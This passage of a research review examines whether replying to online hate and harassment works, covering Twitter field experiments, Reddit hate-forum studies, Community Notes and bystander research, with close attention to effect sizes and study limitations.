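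Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, also found that a message needed backing from the right authority to work. They sampled 957 Twitter users across the Arab world, two-thirds of them in the Gulf states, who had used slurs against Shia Muslims. In February 2018 they replied to some of them from the account of an invented Gulf user called Mohammed Ahmed, and sent nothing to a control group. One message criticised the abuse. Others reminded the recipient that Arabs, or Muslims, share an identity, with or without an endorsement from prominent figures.

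Only the endorsed appeal to a shared religion made a consistent difference. People who got it sent roughly one fewer anti-Shia tweet than the control group the next day, 1.6 fewer over the rest of that week, 2.8 fewer in the second week, and 6.4 fewer between days 15 and 30.

Those effects are very large, since the average user had posted only 4.9 anti-Shia tweets before the experiment in a period as long as the last one. Judging by the first-day figures, the group who got this message also started out posting more abuse than average, and such groups tend to fall back anyway. Siegel and Badaan address this well with a model that accounts for each user's earlier anti-Shia tweets, which still shows about 75 percent fewer anti-Shia tweets in the last period. The effect is probably real, but its size is doubtful until someone repeats the experiment on new users.

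The other messages had little effect. Among users whose own contacts posted a lot of anti-Shia content, those who received the plain criticism posted 0.64 more anti-Shia tweets the next day than the control group. But that was one of 40 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce a couple of false positives. In Yemen, Syria and Iraq, even the endorsed religious message had no statistically significant effect. Siegel and Badaan suggest that a rebuke on Twitter has little influence during a sectarian war, but they also note that their sample there was small. The estimate for days 15 to 30 was 6.2 fewer tweets, almost the same as in the Gulf, so the small sample may fully explain the lack of statistical significance.

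### What the reply says

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, kept the sender constant and varied the words. Between November 2020 and January 2021 they replied to racist or xenophobic tweets in English from six accounts that gave no hint of the owner's sex or ethnicity. Of the 1,350 users in the analysis, 538 got no reply. The others got one of three kinds:

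- **Empathy:** a reminder that African Americans read such tweets and that "it really hurts to see people use language like this".
- **Warning:** for example, "remember that your friends and family can see this tweet too".
- **Humour:** a picture of an animal getting in the way, with a caption such as "It's time to stop tweeting".

Over the next four weeks, people who got the empathy message posted 0.10 standard deviations fewer xenophobic tweets than the control group. They were also 0.21 standard deviations more likely to delete the original tweet. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

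By the team's own conversions, the first figure means 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets per person over four weeks. One standard deviation was therefore about 13 tweets, a wide spread that probably reflects a few people who post a great deal of abuse. The second figure means that deletion rose by 8.4 percentage points, or about one extra deletion for every 12 empathetic replies.

Even these modest effects are uncertain. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the reply did nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. It was 0.009 for deletion and 0.056 for later xenophobic tweets. Testing several outcomes makes a chance finding more likely, and correcting for this raised the values to 0.053 and 0.112. A joint test across the outcomes did support some effect of empathy (p = 0.017).

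The team had also committed in advance to measuring the share of each person's tweets that were xenophobic, and that share didn't clearly change. People who got the empathy message sent about 92 fewer tweets in total, so the drop in hate speech seems to be part of a general drop in tweeting.

Several of the same researchers ran a larger experiment a year later (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*). Between November 2021 and January 2022, they replied to xenophobic tweets by users who were probably in the United States. Their analysis covers 2,102 senders, of whom 632 got no reply. Three of the four messages encouraged the sender to take the target's perspective. One asked the sender to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the group it attacked, and another to "think about the last time someone attacked you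 on Twitter". The third mentioned a friend or colleague from that group who had received such tweets. The fourth simply expressed disapproval and reminded the sender that Twitter is nicer when people are respectful.

In the control group, 5.1 percent deleted their tweet, compared with 8.7 percent of those who got one of the three perspective messages. That difference, about one extra deletion for every 28 replies, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Of those who got a disapproving message, 6.6 percent deleted their tweet, which is too close to the control group to count as an effect. The message about being attacked oneself did slightly better than the other two perspective messages, but the difference could be due to chance.

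The results for later posts were weaker. Over four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6 percent of what the control group posted and 0.3 percent of what the perspective groups posted, but the share varied so much from person to person that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.178).

Gennaro and colleagues also counted what other users did with the original tweet. Xenophobic tweets that got no reply averaged 1.98 likes over the four weeks, while those that got a perspective message averaged 0.91. Average retweets also fell, from 0.28 to 0.14, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The team counted deleted tweets as having no likes, but the rise in deletions probably doesn't explain the fall in likes. Deleting an extra 3.6 percent of tweets, at about two likes each, would lower the average by about 0.07 likes, and the actual fall was more than one. The team thinks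 this loss of approval may be one reason some senders backed down. Correcting for multiple tests also weakens the result for likes, raising the p-value from 0.040 to 0.080.

None of these experiments tested ordinary disagreement, which is probably what most people would write. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* is an observational study of more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions over four years from 2015. It found that later hate and toxicity were lowest after replies that stated a plain opinion without insults, even when they contained no facts. Because the study relied on matching rather than random assignment, some of that may come from calm people joining discussions that were already calm.

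*Don't @ Me* (Munger, 2021) suggests that wording also matters for a different kind of abuse, incivility in political arguments. In an experiment in October 2016, during the US presidential election, Munger replied to people who were being uncivil. He reports that messages with a moral appeal reduced incivility more than messages without one.

### The effects in one unit

The four main experiments report their results in different ways, but three of them allow a rough conversion into abusive posts per person.

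| Experiment | Reply that did best | People who got it | Fewer abusive posts per person in about a month | Extra deletions per 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munger | Rebuke from a white man with many followers | 50 | About 4 | Not measured |
| Siegel and Badaan | Endorsed appeal to shared religion | About 160 | About 12 | Not measured |
| Hangartner and colleagues | Empathy | 259 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
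| Gennaro and colleagues | Any of three perspective messages | 1,093 | No clear change | 3.6 |

The two smallest groups show the largest effects, a familiar pattern in research. When a group is small, only a large difference is statistically significant, so small experiments with significant results tend to be ones where luck exaggerated the effect. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people in each group. Adjusting for people's past behaviour reduces that number somewhat, but none of these experiments came near it.

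There is also a more favourable explanation. Munger, like Siegel and Badaan, chose people who used particular slurs, some of them very often, and someone who posts forty slurs a month has more to cut than someone who posts one. Both studies also chose senders or endorsers who might matter to the recipient, while the later experiments used deliberately neutral strangers. A trial that sent the later messages from high-status members of the harasser's own group would help separate the two explanations.

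The best-known formal review had too little evidence to settle these questions. In *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate*, Windisch, Wiedlitzka and colleagues (2022) searched for controlled studies from 1990 to 2020, and searched again in March 2022, for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of research on social policy. They found 22 promising reports but could combine only two, neither of which was one of the four Twitter experiments. One evaluated a set of social media campaigns with slogans such as "I Am Your Friend", and the other analysed 1,469 posts by 180 people.

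Together the two studies showed a reduction in hate of 0.134 standard deviations. The review's abstract gives the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, as −0.321 to −0.054. Such an interval is normally centered on the estimate, which would make the upper end +0.054. The second minus sign is therefore probably a misprint, and the interval probably includes zero, meaning no effect.

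Windisch and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to tell whether online interventions work, not that they fail. Their review also couldn't have shown much about harassment, because its definition of hate speech deliberately excluded harassment, trolling and cyberbullying, in which someone repeatedly targets a particular person.

### Deletion without a change of mind

Somebody who deletes a racist tweet may be ashamed of it, or may not want their boss to see it. None of the four Twitter experiments can show which. Munger says he doesn't know whether his message changed anyone's attitudes or offline behavior.

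Recipients' replies suggest that few of them changed their minds. Gennaro and colleagues read all 418 replies to their messages. Only 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the abuse or attacked the sender, and 225 were neutral. In Munger's experiment, about 30 percent of the men answered, and some abused his account. He thinks this early defiance may have hidden part of the effect in the first week.

Whether a harasser changes his mind may matter less to the target than to the researcher. If Colin deletes his insult because he is worried about his customers, Dana still doesn't have to look at it. But deletion helps less than it sounds, because these replies came up to 24 hours after the post, when many of the people who would see it probably already had. The researchers also tracked accounts rather than people, so someone who continued under another name would look like a success.

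### Suspended accounts and short follow-up

Twitter suspended many of the people in these experiments, and others closed their accounts or made them private. If the replies affected who disappeared, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. And if the worst harassers disappeared from every group, the results would describe only the milder ones.

The first problem, missing accounts, looks minor. Munger counted missing men as posting no slurs, which overstates the effect of any message that drove people off the site. When he assumed instead that they had carried on as before, the first week's effect fell only from 0.26 to 0.25 slurs a day. Siegel and Badaan had lost 162 of their 957 users by the last period, and counting those users as silent reduced the effect from 6.4 tweets to 5.2. Hangartner and colleagues excluded 230 accounts, and Gennaro and colleagues excluded 339, of which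 Twitter had suspended 253. Losses were similar across the groups in both experiments, except that the group sent one of Gennaro and colleagues' perspective messages had a loss rate about four percentage points lower than the control group's.

About one in seven of the people Gennaro and colleagues enrolled were missing from the analysis. Twitter had suspended some of them, and those were probably among the most abusive. We can therefore learn little from the study about the harassers most people would most like to stop.

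The follow-up periods were also short. Hangartner, Gennaro and their colleagues stopped after four weeks, and Siegel and Badaan after 30 days. Munger tracked his subjects for two months, and the effect he found had disappeared by the end. It would be surprising if the effect of one sentence from a stranger lasted much longer, and none of these experiments tested what happens when the same person receives the message again.

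### Does any of this apply to X?

All four experiments ended before Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022. The platform has since cut back its moderation, which could make replies more or less effective. There may now be more committed harassers on the site, and replies seem least likely to influence them. But a reply may also have more effect if it is the only objection a harasser gets.

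The newer experiments extend the old ones more than they repeat them. Gennaro and colleagues (2025), who did their fieldwork before Twitter's sale, come closest to replicating the 2021 experiment. They confirmed its result on deletion but not on later posts. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (2024) tested similar prewritten messages on X after the sale and found instead that a warning of consequences reduced hate speech.

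The largest recent trial on X tested prevention rather than replies. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, studied 73,136 users in Nigeria who had engaged with hate speech against the country's ethnic groups. From November 2023 to April 2024, they targeted a randomly chosen half of these users with paid advertisements containing a 42-second video of Nigerian celebrities. Slightly fewer than half of the targeted users received one. Hate posts fell by 2.5 percent among all targeted users and by an estimated 5.5 percent among those who received an advertisement. About three-quarters of the reduction lasted for the next four months.

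So a message can still change what people post on X, and the change can last longer than a few weeks. But the advertisements appeared more than 900,000 times to 17,650 people, or about 50 times each, while the men in Munger's experiment got one tweet each. Two results resemble those of the earlier experiments. Users posted 4.6 percent less of everything, so the fall in hate may again partly reflect people using the site less. The reduction also came from people who had posted relatively little hate beforehand, and Jahani and colleagues found no significant change among the more hateful half.

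### Attacks on particular people

One experiment did study people who were harassing particular targets. In *Combating the Harassment of Online Activists in Authoritarian Settings*, Ferrali and Larreguy (2024) analysed a trial by a campaign organisation in a country they leave unnamed to protect the organisation from reprisals. The harassers questioned the values and loyalty to the country of opposition figures and people who had voiced similar views.

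The organisation used the Perspective API to find abusive replies, kept those that scored above 0.9, and checked by hand that they broke Twitter's rules. It then randomly assigned harasser-target pairs to one of three groups. In the first, it reported the abuse to Twitter and posted a public message in which it disclosed the report, condemned the harasser and supported the target. In the second, it reported the abuse but messaged the target privately. In the third, it did nothing. The analysis covers 391 harassers and 1,020 targets.

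The harassers wrote to their targets about as often as before and in language about as toxic, and all of them stayed active. Twitter had told the organisation that the posts it reported weren't harassment, so the threat in the public message came to nothing. Many of the harassers may not have been ordinary users. The typical account had ten followers and almost no personal details, and Ferrali and Larreguy suspect that government agents ran some of the accounts. Agents paid to abuse an activist would have little reason to care that a stranger disapproves.

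The replies did seem to affect the targets. Targets the organisation defended in public posted slightly less afterwards, and their followers engaged less with their posts. Targets who got a private message posted slightly more and gained about 1.5 percent more followers. These effects were small, and several could be due to chance, but the difference between public and private support was statistically significant. Ferrali and Larreguy think the public messages frightened people, because in that country a public defence of an activist can attract the authorities as well as harassers.

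## When replies and corrections provoke more hostility

In the Twitter experiments, researchers wrote civil replies, and some recipients still lashed out. Ordinary people who answer abuse are often much ruder, so most evidence about replies that go wrong comes from unprompted conversations that researchers collected later. The conversations below mostly involve hate speech, while the correction studies involve false claims, often about politics. None of this research covers a campaign against one person.

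### Insulting the harasser

Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2024), in *Hostile Counterspeech Drives Users From Hate Subreddits*, studied first-time posters in 25 Reddit forums devoted to hatred of some group, all of which Reddit later shut down. They paired each newcomer who got a reply with a similar newcomer who got none, and checked whether each one later posted in another thread. They didn't count further posts in the same thread, because a newcomer who stays to argue with a reply isn't necessarily settling into the forum.

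Polite counter-speech made no difference to whether newcomers to hate groups came back. Newcomers who got counter-speech that attacked them personally were 12% less likely to come back than those who got no reply. If 50 of every 100 unanswered newcomers came back, about 44 of every 100 insulted ones would. Personal attacks also put newcomers off ordinary forums. The insulted newcomers to hate groups were still just as likely as the unanswered ones to be active somewhere on Reddit over the following year. Insults seem to have driven a few people out of one forum but not off Reddit, and those people may have moved to a worse forum.

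The 2026 version of this work covers 104 hate forums and the 16,513 matched sets of newcomers described earlier. Newcomers who got counter-speech were 2.0 percentage points less likely than comparable newcomers to keep posting in the forum, or about one person in 50. Unlike in the earlier version, extra toxicity in the reply made no clear difference. Hateful replies, which are a form of welcome in such a forum, were associated with a 3.1-point rise in the likelihood of continued posting.

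The two versions conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the team measured rudeness differently in each. Google's Perspective API scores toxicity separately from attacks on the person a comment answers, and the two scores were almost unrelated in these forums. For example, a reply full of swearing about politicians is toxic but doesn't insult the newcomer. In 2024 the attack score predicted whether newcomers left, while toxicity made no difference in either version.

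They do disagree about polite replies, and the 2026 version is more convincing on this point. Only about 31 percent of the replies that the 2024 team's main detector labelled as counter-speech were labelled correctly, so most of the "polite counter-speech" may have been something else. A second detector gave similar results but was right only half the time. For the 2026 version, a much larger language model labelled each comment five times, and the team kept the labels on which at least four answers agreed. The effect is also small enough that the earlier study could have missed it. If 55 percent of newcomers who get no reply carry on and 53 percent of those who get one do, the ratio is 0.96, which is hard to tell from 1 with only 25 forums.

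The 2024 result got the publicity, though. Lee's article for the researchers' own institute, *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit*, reported that counter-speech was ineffective however people delivered it. One of the researchers, Keith Burghardt, told Lee that hostility "could create flame wars", and the 2026 version has evidence for that. Counter-speech in these forums was on average 88 percent more toxic than ordinary replies. The team's published examples range from "That's a bit of a generalization, don't you think?" to "ok incel". The difference remained after the team removed quotations and replaced common slurs with the word "person", so it isn't just a result of people quoting slurs to condemn them.

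More toxic replies tended to draw more toxic answers from newcomers. Even mild counter-speech drew more toxic answers than other mild replies did, so tone can't be the whole explanation. In a forum whose members gather to disparage some group, any disagreement probably provokes hostility.

The immediate and later effects go in opposite directions here, as they did in Colin's thread. Someone who wants fewer recruits to a hate forum might accept a nastier thread if it means one fewer regular for every 50 replies. That trade-off is much worse if the target is reading. In most of the team's checks, toxicity led to little or no extra reduction, so the insults seem to do harm without a clear benefit.

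### The words that bring a harasser back

*Echoes of Discord* (Song, Perez and colleagues, 2025) examined what harassers did in the same thread after someone opposed them. It used 5,723 pairs of a hateful comment and an opposing reply, from 42 Reddit forums between 2019 and 2021. The harasser didn't come back in 33 percent of cases, and returned with a comment that wasn't hateful in 47 percent. In the other 20 percent, or about 30 percent of the cases where the harasser came back, they posted another hateful comment.

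The share of harassers who went quiet is probably an underestimate. Song and colleagues kept only pairs in which somebody had answered the counter-speech, because a thread can end for many reasons. This excludes every harasser who read the reply, said nothing and let the thread end, which is the outcome many repliers hope for. The paper also defines hate speech broadly. In its opening example, one user abuses another for eating fast food despite thinking it wrong. A third user says that people like the abuser give vegans a bad name, and the abuser replies with another insult. That is closer to Colin's kind of abuse than to an organised hate group's.

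Replies after which harassers returned contained more second-person words such as "you", more negative language, more emotionally charged language and less positive language than replies followed by silence. When harassers did return, words expressing respect more often came before a calm comment, while aggressive words and exclamations more often came before a hateful one. Words of forgiveness also more often came before a calm comment, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

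Song and colleagues link the word "you" to any return, and most returns weren't hateful, so their finding doesn't by itself justify a rule against saying it. Counting pronouns doesn't distinguish "what happened to you at the depot?", which might bring Colin back to explain himself, from "you always do this", which might bring him back angry.

The team also tested whether software could predict the harasser's reaction, which would help warn someone before they post. They scored each model from 0 to 1 with a measure called F1, which is high only when a model catches most cases and raises few false alarms. Always guessing that the harasser would return calmly scored 0.31. A small version of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model, scored only slightly more, 0.33, with no special training. BERT, an older kind of model, scored 0.77 after training on the collection and some related tasks. The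 Llama score dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence of what the far stronger models of late 2026 could do.

The BERT score probably overstates how well a warning tool would work. The averages that Song and colleagues publish are possible only if they tested BERT on equal numbers of each outcome, but tested the trained version of Llama on the natural mix, in which hateful returns are rarer. On that mix, roughly a third of BERT's warnings of a hateful return would be false.

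BERT predicted what a harasser would do next almost as well from the hateful comment alone (0.73) as from the comment and the reply together (0.77). Much of the information that predicts his behavior is therefore available before anyone replies. The wording of a reply matters, but perhaps less than advice on wording implies, and perhaps less than which comments people answer.

### Opinions, facts and organised opponents

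Replies can also make a whole discussion more hostile, including for people who never saw the original abuse. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examined 1.15 million German tweets from 2015 to 2018, taken from discussions under posts by news organisations, journalists, bloggers and politicians. It tracked what a person tweeted after getting a reply, how 3,569 long discussions developed, and how the general tone changed from day to day. It measured hate, toxicity and extremity, which it defined as how closely tweets resembled those of two organised political groups.

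| What the earlier tweets contained | Hate and toxicity afterwards | Extreme speech afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A plain opinion, without insults | Lower on all three scales | Lower |
| Sarcasm, irony or cynicism | Lower in long discussions | Lower in long discussions and from day to day |
| Facts, questions or exposed contradictions | Toxicity lower in the next tweets and from day to day | Higher on all three scales |
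| Mentions of the author's own group or another | Mostly higher | Mostly higher |
| Fear | Higher on all three scales | Higher |

Surprisingly, facts did worse than bare opinion. The researchers suggest that evidence for one side prompts the other side to look for counter-arguments. But their category of constructive comments also includes criticizing people's choice of words and exposing their hypocrisy, which can offend much more than a statistic. The increase in extremity also isn't necessarily a backlash. One of the two groups, Reconquista Internet, was founded to oppose hate, so a discussion that filled with people talking like its members would also count as more extreme.

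The success of plain opinion also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers classified every tweet in these discussions, whether or not it answered any hate. One of their examples of an opinion, a remark that most people don't care which policies a government pursues, isn't counter-speech in any strong sense. The result suggests that calm disagreement does no harm and may cool things down, but it doesn't show that "I think that's unfair to Dana" would calm Colin.

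Mentions of groups were associated with more hostility even when the author meant to include everyone. The researchers' example of an inclusive tweet recommends reading the German constitution because it applies to all. Such a reply may remind people which camp they belong to by naming both. This could be a problem for people answering hate speech, since it's difficult to defend refugees without mentioning them. The tweets contained too few appeals to empathy for the researchers to test, so the result doesn't contradict the experiments in which an empathetic message led some people to delete racist posts.

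Several of these patterns were stronger when an organised group was involved. Reconquista Germanica, which formed in late 2016 and early 2017, supported the anti-immigration party AfD, and Reconquista Internet formed in April 2018 to counter it. In discussions or periods when either was active, plain opinions and sarcasm tended to work better, while facts raised extremity further and mentions of groups did more harm. One possible explanation is that losing an argument is worse for a member whose comrades are watching, and a factual rebuttal gives them all something to attack, while sarcasm may give them less. The researchers didn't test this.

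Anger usually made things worse, except while Reconquista Internet was active, when angrier days were followed by less hate and fewer extreme speakers. Hate and toxicity also dipped after the group launched. Large street protests took place that same summer, so the group may not be the cause.

Organising people to reply also carries risks. When members of #iamhere replied to a post in such numbers that they swamped the conversation, other users accused them of bullying. The network's rules require members to be respectful, and each reply may well have been, but so many strangers arriving at once can look like a mob to the people receiving the replies.

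### Being corrected in public

One experiment has directly tested factual replies. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) identified 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political stories, such as a claim that Donald Trump had evicted a disabled veteran for owning a therapy dog. The researchers replied from accounts that were at least three months old and had at least 1,000 followers, politely saying that the story might not be true and linking to a fact-check.

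According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, in the 24 hours after people were corrected, the news sources they retweeted were about 1 percent less accurate and just over 1 percent more partisan, and the language of their retweets was about 3 percent more toxic. The tweets they wrote themselves didn't change. These shifts are small. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, a 3 percent rise would raise an average score from 0.200 to 0.206. The researchers also measured what these users passed on to their followers, not hostility towards the person who corrected them.

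David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks the correction shifted people's attention from accuracy to something social, such as embarrassment. People take time over their own tweets but retweet quickly, so a distraction would mainly affect retweets. Reactance, the urge to resist pressure, would also fit, but it would more naturally affect what people write. The effect was slightly larger when the correcting account seemed to share the recipient's politics. That seems to conflict with Munger's finding that a high-status member of the harasser's own group had the most influence. Perhaps being corrected by one's own side is more embarrassing, which might stop someone from using a slur but only distract someone who has shared a false story.

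Rand and other colleagues had found earlier that neutral reminders about accuracy improved what people shared. He points out that reading a private reminder is very different from having one's own tweet questioned in public. That makes publicity a plausible cause, but the two kinds of message also differ in other ways. For example, a reminder doesn't accuse anyone. Researchers would have to send the same correction publicly to some people and privately to others to isolate the effect of publicity.

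Since late 2022, most public corrections on X have come from Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts. A note appears beneath a post once raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues, 2024) examines 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts that received a note, comparing replies written before and after the note appeared.

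After a note appeared on a misleading post, replies were angrier. The average anger score, a software estimate of how likely a text is to express anger, rose 13.2 percent, from 0.154 to about 0.174. Moral outrage, which the researchers calculated by multiplying the anger and disgust scores, rose 16.0 percent. Anger rose about as much under non-political posts as under political ones, but disgust rose clearly only under political ones. In the researchers' own checks, most of this anger was directed at the misleading post or its author, so people may well have been enforcing a norm, but the author still gets the same notifications as any target of a pile-on.

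Some of the rise may come from a change in who replied. Half the notes took more than a day to appear, and by then about four-fifths of the replies had usually arrived. If an author's fans reply in the first hours and critics arrive once they have a note to cite, the average anger in replies rises even though nobody has become angrier. Chuai and colleagues show that the tone of replies was steady before the notes and changed abruptly when they appeared, which rules out a gradual drift but not a sudden arrival of critics.

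### People with more invested

If the audience's anger provoked people whose posts were corrected, they should post more, or more nastily, after a note. Several of the same researchers tested this on a much larger scale in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026). They followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and four weeks after a correction. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared how much these accounts changed with how much accounts changed when a note was proposed on their posts but never became visible.

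The estimated average change in the number of posts was about zero, with a margin of less than 3 percent either way. Whether the replies around the note became more outraged made no detectable difference. On this evidence, the crowd's anger does not lead authors to post less or more.

Not all accounts followed the average. The quarter that had posted the most misleading material before the note went on to post 10.2 percent more than comparable accounts without one. Accounts also posted 9.0 percent more after a correction if at least two of their posts in the previous four weeks had attracted proposed notes that hadn't become visible. The other traits that Chuai and colleagues checked, including follower count, political leaning and how toxic the account's earlier posts were, didn't predict a different reaction. Misleading posts from the most misleading quarter of accounts rose by an estimated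 8.3 percent, but that result weakens after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The clearest increase was in misleading posts that were neither political nor especially toxic, and the researchers found no significant rise in highly toxic posts.

This counts as backfire as defined earlier, but the increase was in misinformation, not abuse. It doesn't contradict Mosleh and colleagues, who found no change in what people wrote themselves. Chuai and colleagues counted only original posts, so if the people who were corrected retweeted nastier material, their data wouldn't include it.

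Results on hate speech weakly support the same pattern. In the 2026 version of the work on hate forums, counter-speech had no statistically significant effect on most people posting for a second or third time. The estimates leaned towards less posting, though, and the second- and third-time groups were only a half and a third the size of the newcomer group, so the effect may have been too hard to detect. In Jahani and colleagues' trial in Nigeria, the improvement came from people who had posted relatively little hate.

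Hemphill and colleagues' bot on Reddit produced the opposite pattern. Habitual insulters improved the most, and insults rose slightly among people who had posted none before. The findings may conflict because repeat offending can come from either habit or belief. Someone who often insults people may just have a bad habit, which a reminder can interrupt. People who often post hate or falsehoods are more likely to believe in a cause, and a rebuke from outside does nothing to weaken that belief. A person with a clean record may resent being told off for one bad comment, especially if the detector was wrong. If that is right, the number of Colin's past offences is a poor guide to how he will react unless we also know what kind they were.

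### What matching can't rule out

Of these results, only those from the field experiments come from random assignment. Hickey and colleagues matched newcomers on four characteristics in the 2024 version (account age and the first comment's length, sentiment, and place in the thread) and on 13 in the 2026 version. Matching on more characteristics helps, but it only balances the ones the researchers recorded.

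The whole 2.0-point effect could appear even if the replies did nothing, as long as the 13 characteristics didn't capture a modest difference in people's motives. Suppose that some newcomers to a hate forum are passers-by who drop in to be provocative, and 35 percent of them post again. The rest want company, and 60 percent of them post again. If passers-by write comments that attract more replies, they might make up 40 percent of the newcomers who get counter-speech but only 32 percent of those who don't. Then 50 percent of the newcomers who get counter-speech would post again, compared with 52 percent of those who don't.

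The same goes for the 3.1-point rise after hateful replies, since regulars may be good at spotting newcomers who already think as they do and would probably have stayed anyway. Some accounts may also disappear because Reddit suspended them. A comment vile enough to attract counter-speech may also be reported, and a suspended account looks the same as one whose owner chose to stop posting.

Hickey and colleagues repeated their analysis with different thresholds, forum sizes and matching methods, and counter-speech was nearly always associated with less posting. The effect was no longer significant when they combined a simpler form of matching with the strictest rule for labelling counter-speech. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one arbitrary choice. They do little to address hidden motives, because every version uses the same recorded information.

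In a heated thread, the same thing may prompt both a rude reply and a rude response to it. After a terrorist attack, people write angrier replies about refugees and angrier tweets in response, and both would increase even if nobody read anyone else's tweets. The researchers who studied German Twitter reduced this problem for individual replies by matching on the wording of the earlier tweet and on features of the user and the discussion. They didn't use matching for whole discussions and days, and they say those results can't show cause and effect. Song and colleagues didn't match at all, so the words on their list are associated with hateful responses but may not provoke them.

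Studies of Community Notes have a similar problem. A note becomes visible when raters from different sides agree that it is helpful. That probably happens more readily when a claim is plainly false, and people who post such claims may behave differently afterwards whether or not a note appears. Chuai and colleagues adjusted for the helpfulness scores and got the same result. They couldn't include accounts that X had suspended or that users had closed or made private, and some of the angriest users may have been in that group.

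Volunteers could resolve part of this uncertainty with an experiment. A group such as #iamhere could write two civil replies to each abusive comment, one giving a plain opinion and the other correcting a fact, and toss a coin to decide which to post. After a few thousand comments, the group would know which kind of reply draws more abuse, because the harasser's character would not affect which one they received. The experiment would not measure the effect of insults, because someone would have to agree to send them.

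## How replies change what bystanders do

Hundreds of people may read Colin's insult and Ruth's reply without responding. The reply could lead some of them to support Dana, to believe Ruth has dealt with the matter, or to attack Colin. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, mostly by showing people an invented exchange and asking what they would do. Some of these studies are about hate speech. Others are about cyberbullying, which is closer to sustained harassment, although most of the cyberbullying studies show people only single incidents.

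### Why most people do nothing

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané argued that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. One reason is diffusion of responsibility. *When Online Harassment Is Perceived as Justified* (Blackwell, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a person's assumption that others are responsible for acting or have already acted. Each onlooker becomes less likely to help, but the target can still get help. If five people see an insult and each has a 20 percent chance of objecting, the chance that somebody objects is 67 percent. If fifty people see it and each has a 2 percent chance of objecting, that chance is 64 percent.

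Latané and Darley later broke the decision to help into five steps. People have to notice the event, see it as an emergency, feel responsible, work out how to help, and then act. Karasavva and Mikami applied all five steps to online aggression in *The Bystander Intervention Model and Cyber Aggression*, a study of 1,093 young adults.

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Attention*, report that fewer than 30 percent of young adults who see cyberbullying do anything about it, and that most of those who do only flag the post or take a similarly quiet step. They watched 34 people use a simulated social network in which language models played bullies, targets and onlookers. Some participants repeatedly scrolled past bullying they could recognise, and others confused the target with the bully for up to half an hour. Those who did act usually wrote privately to the target first, and objected in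 public only once they started thinking about the people watching.

Severe abuse makes people somewhat more willing to act. Li, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Big Five traits and cyberbullying severity as predictors of cyberbystander behavior*, showed 303 American adults screenshots of Instagram exchanges and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to respond in various ways. People rated themselves about 19 points less likely to scroll past severe bullying than a friendly exchange. But scrolling past was still the likeliest response to severe bullying, about 11 points ahead of supporting the target.

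Ruth's reply could affect several of the five steps. It shows people who skimmed Colin's post that something is wrong, and it gives them an example of what to say. But it also gives them a reason to feel the job is done. So the theory doesn't predict whether her reply will bring in more helpers or fewer.

### When one objection leads to another

The most direct evidence that objections spread comes from *Sanctioning hate*, a set of experiments in which people came across hate speech online and could respond to it. Those who could see that somebody had already objected were more likely to object too. They also judged the hate speech less appropriate, but they didn't judge it any more acceptable to rebuke people for it. Fear may matter as well, since people who answer abuse expect less retaliation when they aren't the only ones doing it, according to the Dangerous Speech Project.

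A single objection may not be enough, though. Zapata, Sulik and colleagues (2024) showed people in the UK illustrated scenes of hate speech in two experiments, with 329 and 269 participants. Whether three bystanders objected or stayed silent changed how harmful people judged the incident to be, but the response of a lone bystander didn't. Opposition seemed to affect these judgments only when most of the people present expressed it. If the same holds in Dana's forum, Ruth's reply might achieve little until a few others join her, and they may also be waiting for others to join first.

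### Four replies to a racist tweet

Jia and Schumann's experiment, *Tackling hate speech online*, compared different kinds of reply. In July 2022 they recruited 250 UK adults, 246 of whom they analysed, and showed each a short Twitter thread in which one user attacked another with an anti-Chinese comment. A control group of 50 saw only this exchange. The others also saw a reply from a third user, who either tried to educate the harasser, called on others to intervene, changed the subject or insulted the harasser. Everyone then rated how likely they were to respond in eight ways, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

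Jia and Schumann made specific predictions for each reply, and only one held. People who saw somebody change the subject were about 0.56 standard deviations more inclined to ignore the abuse than people who saw no reply. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, so chance may have inflated the estimate.

The averages for all five groups, three of which appear below for each type of reply, suggest something that the predictions didn't cover.

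| Reply that people saw | Would ignore the abuse | Would report it | Would insult the harasser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 3.70 | 2.06 |
| Educating the harasser | 4.10 | 3.22 | 1.48 |
| Calling on others to intervene | 3.45 | 3.71 | 1.84 |
| Changing the subject | 4.16 | 3.60 | 1.48 |
| Insulting the harasser | 3.94 | 3.30 | 1.70 |

People were almost as inclined to ignore the abuse after somebody tried to educate the harasser as after somebody changed the subject. Jia and Schumann think that changing the subject may signal that the abuse isn't serious. That can't explain the similar result after a serious rebuttal. Diffusion of responsibility can, because a reader who sees a competent answer may feel that no more is needed. People were less inclined than the control group to ignore the abuse only after a call for help, which made it clear that more was needed.

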